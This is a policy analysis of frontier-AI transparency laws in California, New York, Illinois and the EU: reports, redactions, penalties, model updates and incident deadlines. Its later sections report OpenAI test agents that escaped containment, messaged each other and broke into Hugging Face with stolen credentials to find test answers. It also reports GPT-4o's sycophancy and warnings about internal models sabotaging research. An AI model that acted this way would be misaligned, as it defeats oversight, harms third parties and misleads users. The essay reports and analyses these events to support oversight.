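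The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds two requirements. Companies must provide their risk summaries in a format that computers can process, which should make developers easier to compare. From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has followed its framework and published what the law requires. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have nothing comparable. The public will be able to read an outsider's judgement on whether Google follows its own rules, though METR stresses that the auditor checks procedures, not whether the models are safe.

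### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act sets out general duties, and a Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet them. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the European market, it must send the AI Office a *Model Report*. According to METR, the report must describe the model's architecture, abilities and intended operation. It must also explain how the company identified and analysed the risks, what safeguards it applied and what part independent evaluators played, and justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. California requires assessment results but no such justification. A company could therefore comply there by summarising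 a worrying result and still release the model, unless its own framework forbids the release.

The Code covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the state laws do, but adds harmful manipulation. Google's framework also includes manipulation, so Google assesses a risk that Californian law does not require it to report.

The public sees much less of this information than the AI Office does. A signatory has to publish a summary of its framework or Model Report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act itself, however, requires providers of general-purpose models, including models well below the 10^25 line, to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The summary gives authors and publishers a starting point, but it does not list every work in the data.

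California makes developers publish the most important document, their report, but a few paragraphs might satisfy the law. In Europe, the report goes to the AI Office rather than the public. It should contain much of what Google keeps out of its model cards, such as details of the architecture, but outsiders have to trust the AI Office to read it critically.

### When the documents are due

All three states require the developer to publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Releases that a company labels "experimental" are not exempt. If SB 53 had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if the model was above the computing threshold, the report would have been due by the day of release, not three weeks later.

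Limited releases are harder to judge because the definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. For example, cybersecurity defenders used Gemini 4 Argon before its safety documents came out. If they were mainly evaluating Argon for Google, the company had not yet deployed it. If they were mainly using it to protect their own systems, and Argon is above the threshold, the law required a report on the day they got access. An outsider can't tell which description fits without knowing what Google and the defenders had agreed.

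The European deadline is stricter in one way, because developers must send the Model Report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market. Updates and incidents have separate deadlines. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report an incident, and California allows 15 days.

### What a breach costs

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't, because its penalty section does not mention them.

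New York and Illinois also cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million but raise the cap to $3 million for later ones. Both can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its ownership statement. Neither state lets private citizens sue under its act.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. Three per cent of that is about $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

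| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, with exceptions |
| Revenue test for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
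| Main public documents | Framework and transparency report | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Training-content summary; safety summaries where necessary |
| Main documents for the regulator | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus ownership statement | Same, plus ownership statement | Full framework, Model Report and incident reports |
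| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws probably influence developers more through the risk of a public lawsuit than through fines. A $1 million fine will not worry Google, but in a lawsuit the attorney general would set out how a company had broken its own safety rules. A company could also face several penalties at once if, for example, it ignored its framework and then published a misleading account of what it had done.

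### What California dropped

SB 1047 would have gone further. It would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation. Developers would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the attorney general on request. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely.

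SB 53 contains none of these. It requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire an auditor. It also has no general rule against releasing a dangerous model. If a company publishes an honest account of a serious risk and follows its own framework, it may release the model without breaking SB 53.

Lobbying was part of the reason. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry, dropping provisions on safety and liability. New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. It originally required large developers to retain outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the act passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has since brought back the audit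 requirement, but not the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

It is hard to tell how much the laws have changed what Google publishes. The separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53 but before it took effect. The EU's duties already applied, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. The 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon is much longer than any of the state laws requires. Google may have written it with regulators in mind, or to answer critics and keep up with rivals.

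The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident.

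This is partly because the law defines most reportable incidents as ones involving death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A serious break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside this definition. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

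In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Something very similar had happened at Hugging Face.

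On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites older California laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, much less than the maximum under SB 53. But the older laws also let Bonta ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer that complies with it can still face a case like this one.

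The complaint's most relevant allegation for disclosure is that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has tested these figures, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. If the figures are roughly right, they are much better evidence for the argument from unequal information than the old tobacco cases. OpenAI would have published a good deal about its failures but left out most of them, and the state would have learned of the rest only by investigating.

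OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

In Europe, developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. With these powers, the AI Office can check what a developer says in its Model Report instead of taking it on trust. But developers submit these reports in confidence, so the public cannot easily judge how thorough they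 are or how hard the office has pressed companies to improve them.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could cancel much of this by passing a law that overrides, or *preempts*, state rules. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have not succeeded so far. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a judge that a particular law is invalid. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

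Congress has not passed a law that overrides the state acts, and several federal bills on frontier AI are still proposals. Meanwhile, the states have been building something close to a national standard by copying one another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that Newsom described the California law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he told reporters that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

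Under the state laws, a developer can meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved that rule for the purpose. Illinois will approve only a federal rule that also requires independent audits. California and Illinois bar their cities and counties from passing separate rules on these risks.

A federal law that replaced the state laws with similar duties would spare Google some paperwork. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, Google would still have to send its Model Reports to the EU, but Americans would lose their legal right to a public report on each model.

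### Developers still write most of the rules

A serious objection to all these laws is that companies largely set the standards they must meet. SB 53 requires Google to describe its approach to ten topics but does not require the approach to be good. Almost all the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and SB 53 does not require one. Even under the European Code, developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

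Fines may make this worse. A prosecutor can check whether a company kept a promise to stop work on a model that reaches a certain test score, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise only to weigh all the evidence carefully. The law may therefore encourage vague frameworks and speed up the shift towards overall judgements that worried Mowshowitz.

Singer and colleagues reply that the state should "trust but verify". It does not yet know enough to write better rules, so it should let companies choose their methods and check the results. Critics can also compare companies' published frameworks. Singer co-wrote the California report that first proposed this approach, so this defence of it is unsurprising. But Singer and colleagues admit that much depends on how California implements the law, including how much detail it expects in a framework. They also want the state to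 ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The reply is a convincing reason not to write detailed technical rules yet, but a less convincing defence of SB 53 as it stands, because California has trusted developers much more than it has checked them. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and it punishes false statements. It does not require audits or regular inspections. In the OpenAI case, the state used a subpoena only after the company's agents had attacked somebody else. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI still had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

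The Illinois audit will help with verification, but an auditor who compares a company with its own framework will pass one that sets itself easy rules and follows them. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which went to committee in May, would address this by making the state's new AI office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would then have to decide what level is unreasonable, and most developers have so far avoided putting a number on that.

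## What developers may withhold

California, New York and the EU all let developers remove sensitive material from public documents, so a company need not publish everything it knows about a model's risks. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but each justifies withholding only certain facts, and a developer can easily use it to withhold others.

### How the exemptions work

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact parts of its published framework or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the removed text for five years. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule, almost word for word.

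The duty to explain a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company that thinks the explanation itself would help an attacker can leave it out too.

Neither law requires developers to get redactions approved in advance or to send a regulator the full text, so an official who doubts a redaction would have to demand the text, for instance with a subpoena. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's law would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see the unredacted safety protocol on request. It would also have required companies to keep that protocol for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Under the final rule, a company could destroy the removed text while people were still using the model, although few models stay in use long enough for that to happen.

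In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends its Model Report to the AI Office and, as METR explains, may make cuts only in the summary it publishes. The Code allows cuts only to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep safeguards effective. It doesn't require the company to explain the cuts. But since the AI Office has the report itself, a company cannot hide a fact from the regulator by calling it a trade secret.

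Developers probably withhold more by leaving information out of their reports than by redacting it. The American laws require only summaries of risk assessments, and summaries omit detail by nature. A company has to give a reason for blacking out a tester's name, but not for leaving the name out from the start, as Google did in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The ban on materially misleading statements sets some limit on omissions, but a summary can lack detail without being misleading.

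### Trade secrets

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's weights are the clearest example. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why developers guard much other information too. It cites an estimate that better algorithms, including better model designs, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that learned of a new design could get the same saving without paying for the failed experiments that led to it.

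Data can be just as valuable. Developers pay people to write and rate answers, and some have sources that nobody else can use, such as YouTube for Google DeepMind. When Google signed the Code of Practice in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill the development and deployment of models in Europe. Protecting trade secrets also serves a public interest, because companies have less reason to pay for expensive research if competitors can read the results for free.

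This is a strong argument for keeping weights, detailed designs, training methods and probably the exact data mixture private. It does not apply to most facts about testing. Knowing that Apollo Research had tested Gemini, or how many days the testers had, would not help a competitor build a better model.

Developers need not keep even the model's version secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, so that outsiders could check whether the public got the version that was tested. The number would reveal nothing about how the model works. They also point out that developers have less respectable motives for secrecy. A company might want to swap versions between the test and the release, or hide its training data to defend itself against copyright claims.

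Training computation is a harder case. Under the formula C = 6ND, the total (C) alone does not reveal the number of active parameters (N) or the amount of data (D), because many combinations give the same total. But anyone who knows two of the three can work out the other. If a developer disclosed 1.2 × 10^26 operations and 40 trillion tokens, a rival could divide the first figure by six times the second and get 500 billion active parameters. Developers therefore have some reason not to publish all these numbers, but much less reason to hide whether the total exceeds the states' threshold of 10^26.

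### Information that helps attackers

Some details would be dangerous if people who wanted to misuse them had access. For example, a precise description of a filter could help people get around it. A good biological test question may contain the knowledge it is meant to test, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that keeps failing.

Publishing a question also spoils it as a test of later models, which may have seen it in their training data and answer from memory instead of working it out. Evaluators therefore sometimes want to hide their questions from the developer as well. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which ran on the company's own servers. Its testers used a "semi-private" set of questions from the ARC-AGI benchmark and held back the fully secret set.

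Suppose an outside laboratory gives a model 100 questions about producing viruses. The questions and answers should stay secret. But other facts about the test would not help anybody make a virus: the laboratory's name, the date, the model version, the number of correct answers, the score an expert would get, and the score at which the developer had said it would add safeguards. Without these facts, readers have to take the developer's word that the model passed.

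Publishing a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can, to a degree, help a terrorist choose a model, but Google already publishes findings of this kind, including that Gemini 3 Pro's answers on nuclear topics were often accurate and usable. A report that a particular safeguard fails is more dangerous. A company has good reason to delay such a report until it has fixed the problem, but that doesn't justify withholding it permanently.

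Some testers may need anonymity, particularly if they work on classified subjects. The developer could then say that a government laboratory did the testing. Google did not give this reason for omitting the testers of Gemini 2.5 from its reports, and it later named three of them to TIME.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. An order to publish a safety report is compelled speech. Whether a court allows it depends largely on which of three tests the court applies.

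The toughest standard is *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires a substantial interest, which the rule must directly advance without going further than necessary. The most lenient is *rational basis* review, which courts have used for disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome.

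The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, California's law on training data, which applies to generative AI developers of any size. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train a model, covering 12 topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. xAI argued that AB 2013 compels speech, is too vague and takes its property by destroying its trade secrets. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public".

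On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He applied intermediate scrutiny, treating the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. The order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), says it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim. More evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more disclosure than necessary.

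xAI's trade-secret claim was weaker. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI described what AI companies in general might lose but identified nothing unusual about its own datasets or how it cleaned them. A day after suing, it also posted a short summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries too. In xAI's favour, the law also covers models released as far back as 2022, before companies knew they would have to disclose anything.

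xAI compares its data to the formula for Coca-Cola, and its opponents compare the summary to an ingredient label, as Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, reported. Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on the can and still keeps the formula secret, which rather helps California. But the analogy is imperfect. Knowing that a drink contains sugar gets a competitor nowhere, while knowing where a rival found its best data might be most of what it takes to copy it.

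The summaries posted so far are too general to reveal much. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data. An illustrator could not learn from this whether a model had trained on a particular drawing. If California accepts summaries like OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that the law destroys its secrets, but the public will learn little.

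The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the rest of the case is on hold until the appeal is over.

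The Ninth Circuit's climate decision of 9 November is a useful guide to which AI disclosures are safest. Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, which are facts about the company itself. The court found two other requirements likely unconstitutional. One covered emissions by suppliers and customers. The other covered climate-related financial risk and would force companies to make predictions and value judgements on a "politically fraught" subject.

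By this reasoning, a state can probably require Google to disclose who tested a model, which version they tested and how it scored. A company's judgement of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the climate risk reports, so SB 53, which requires summaries of such judgements, may be easier to challenge than AB 2013. SB 53 still has a reasonable defence, because developers choose their own methods and summarise assessments they have already made, whereas the climate law imposed a framework on companies. It would be harder to defend in an American court a rule like the European one, which requires a company to justify its remaining risks as acceptable.

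A broad ruling for xAI could endanger all three state frontier laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an advocacy group that filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win but worries that repeated requests for injunctions could leave companies and the public unsure which laws are in force. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief on California's side, which asks for a relaxed test whenever a law gives people accurate information about a product.

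Even a complete victory for xAI would only limit what the state can compel developers to disclose, and would not give Google a reason to withhold a test result that it could safely publish.

### Showing different people different amounts

If a fact is too sensitive for the public, a developer can still show it to somebody. Under graded disclosure, the public, regulators and vetted testers each see a different amount. The virus test might work like this:

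| Information | Public | Regulator | Vetted tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | No | On request | Yes |
| Score and pass mark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tester's name and time spent | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Model version | Identification number | Number and technical details | Access to that version |
| Safeguards | Whether they held | How they work | Access with and without them |

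California and New York already receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and both exempt them from public-records requests. Illinois officials will be able to request an auditor's unredacted report. Gluck notes that California must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing incident reports with other parts of government, while New York leaves this to its office's discretion.

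Graded disclosure is much better than a choice between publishing everything and nothing, but it leaves the public dependent on people whose work it cannot see. A reader of the table's first column would learn that a model scored 60 out of 100, but not whether the questions were any good. The score might also reflect memory more than ability. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's success at drawing a unicorn in computer code, which is less impressive if its training data contained many such drawings.

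The public also cannot tell whether a regulator has read the confidential version closely, or whether the redactions were necessary. A regulator could help by stating that it had read the full text and agreed with the redactions. In California and New York, it would first have to obtain that text.

The public version may also give a very different impression from the confidential one. California alleges that this happened with OpenAI's counts of incidents in which the company lost control of agents. People outside the government could compare the two counts only because the state sued.

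## Reporting changes, internal use and incidents

Even an unredacted safety report can be out of date a month later, because developers keep changing their models after release. They also use some models internally without publishing a report on them. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and at least one of the models involved was never meant for release.

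### How a model changes after release

Further training changes a model most deeply because it alters the weights. A company that retrains a model to improve its programming may accidentally make it worse at something else. The company may also produce fine-tuned variants, which are copies trained further for a particular job, such as finding security flaws. The original model's test results may not apply to these variants.

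Other changes do not alter the model's weights. A model that could only describe a flaw in a program may be able to exploit that flaw once the company connects the model to a computer. A company might also relax a filter that blocked too many harmless chemistry questions. The model would be the same one described in the report, but the product might now answer questions that it refused during testing.

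The product usually keeps its name after such changes. Businesses that use a model through an API can usually choose a dated version and keep using it until the developer retires it, while people who use an app get whichever version the developer is running at the time.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Automated test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released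 the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. By April 2025, the model was noticeably different from the one described in its original safety report.

### Google's cards for changing models

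A Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Kevin Bankston, the policy adviser who had called the first card meager, pointed out that Google might then publish no separate results for fine-tuned versions. He considered this dangerous because such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

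Google soon had two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro to document. In the card of 9 May 2025, it renamed the version it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and named the new version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)". The dates help distinguish the versions, and Google explained the change in a footnote, but a researcher who had recorded a result under the old name had to work out which model it referred to.

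With the new version, scores rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on one coding benchmark but fell from 86.7% to 83.0% on a mathematics test and from 52.9% to 50.8% on a test of factual accuracy. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Google presented the update mainly as an improvement in coding, but it may have been slightly worse for other uses.

Google repeated only some of its dangerous-capability tests on the new version. It reran part of the cyber testing because the March version had set off the cyber alert. For weapons, automated AI research and deception, the results column for the new version reads "N/A". Google assumes that if one model stays under an alert threshold, models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level.

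This saves a great deal of work, and no company could repeat months of testing for every small update. But it depends on abilities growing gradually, and a new training method or tool could make them jump suddenly. It also doesn't help much with changes in behaviour, such as when GPT-4o became more flattering without becoming much more capable.

Google's documents for later models depend heavily on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and refers readers to the 3.6 card for the architecture, training data, hardware, software, safety policies and acceptable uses. The only difference it discloses is that the new model has "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation".

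Those improvements were substantial. The new model scored 65.3% on a test of long software tasks, up from 48.6%, and nearly tripled its predecessor's score on a hard test of general agent abilities. Google ran new safety tests and found that Gemini 3.7 Flash set off the alerts for weapons and cyberattacks but reached no critical level. The card summarizes these results briefly, and Google wrote that the full report would follow "shortly". Referring to an older card is reasonable where nothing has changed, but readers need a clear list of what has changed.

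### When a change requires a new report

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but does not define that term. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Google therefore sets its own threshold and must follow it.

SB 53 lets a developer compare each model update with either the previous version or the last version that had a report. The choice matters when small updates add up. Suppose a developer treats a rise of 10 points on a benchmark as substantial and releases five updates, each 4 points better than the last. Under the first method, it never has to write a new report, although the model gains 20 points. Under the second, the third update brings the gain to 12 points and requires a new report.

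California's trigger also concerns changes to the model, so a looser filter or a new tool may not count. An update like the one that made GPT-4o more flattering might not count either, because flattery has little to do with the catastrophic risks in the law. SB 53 is clearer about changes to the framework. A company that materially changes it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

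The European Code of Practice has a better trigger for updates. A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a new use or a serious incident could all undermine that case. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the European market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance if nothing relevant has changed. But these updates, like the report itself, go to the AI Office and not to the public.

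### Announcing changes in advance

Two existing rules require companies to describe some changes before they make them. Since 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. For example, the manufacturer of an AI program that detects strokes in brain scans might want to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan describes the change, its risks and how the manufacturer will test it. If the agency approves the plan and the retrained program passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

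Under Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in 2021, a large platform must give news businesses at least 14 days' notice of a planned algorithm change that is likely to affect their traffic significantly, but it does not need permission to make the change. It must describe the effect in plain terms. In urgent cases, it can give notice up to 48 hours after the change. These duties apply only to platforms that the government has designated, and it designated none in the code's first four years, so there is little evidence of how well such notices work.

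AI developers could give similar notice of changes they choose to make, such as adding a tool, relaxing a filter, retiring an old version or releasing a retrained one. But they can't give notice of effects they don't know about, such as side effects of training that no test catches, or abilities and ways around safeguards that the developer missed and users discover. Some changes are also too urgent to delay. If someone finds a way to extract weapons instructions from Gemini, Google should fix it that day.

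Neither rule would have prevented the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI could have announced the update two weeks early, but it did not know that the model would flatter people. A change control plan might not have stopped it either, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test for the update to fail. Such plans work much better for a program with one measurable job than for a model with millions of different uses. Still, a public log with the date and purpose of each change would take developers little effort, and users who noticed something odd could at least check whether the model had changed that week.

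### Models used inside the company

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, often to help build the next one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. Their definition of internal deployment also covers publicly available models if the company uses them for sensitive work such as writing training code or testing other models. A definition limited to models the public can't use would miss much of this work.

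Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. They would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
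- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is probably the most useful, because its answer includes a number that outsiders could track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, people would know that AI was building its own successors with much less supervision.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while a trigger catches important changes earlier but relies on the company to notice them. A report could be short if little had changed. Some information could do harm if published. For example, news that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the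 details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

Companies already disclose some facts of this kind. Anthropic reported that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test its Mythos Preview model before using it widely inside the company. It also reported that the model had made its staff about four times as productive on average.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders cannot verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false report would leave a written record. That seems too optimistic if California is right about how many incidents OpenAI left out of its public account.

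SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The law does not specify what a summary must contain, and only officials who need to know may read it. Google said in its September 2025 framework update that it would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for automating AI research.

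### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under the European Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm, as METR's comparison of the laws shows.

| Where | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
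| EU | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code also requires more detail than California does. Developers must explain the root cause and the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. On California's form, developers give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Later additions to the report are optional.

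The public will learn about Californian incidents mainly through the state's reports, which start in 2027. LAist notes that these may be redacted to protect trade secrets.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins

The 2026 incidents show that the starting point of a reporting deadline matters at least as much as its length. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal system. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the next stage did not understand how serious this was.

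On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents moving through OpenAI's network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outage on 4 July led to a security investigation and some repairs, and OpenAI then restarted its cyber evaluations. From 10 July the agents used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their test.

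Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received another alarm on 19 July, linked its agents to the intrusion the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. This was one day after OpenAI made that link, but about eight weeks after its own staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

Neither New York's law nor California's would have required OpenAI to report the alarm of 27 June, because nobody had yet suffered serious harm. If they had, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. A rule that covered such near misses would have had the best chance of preventing the break-in.

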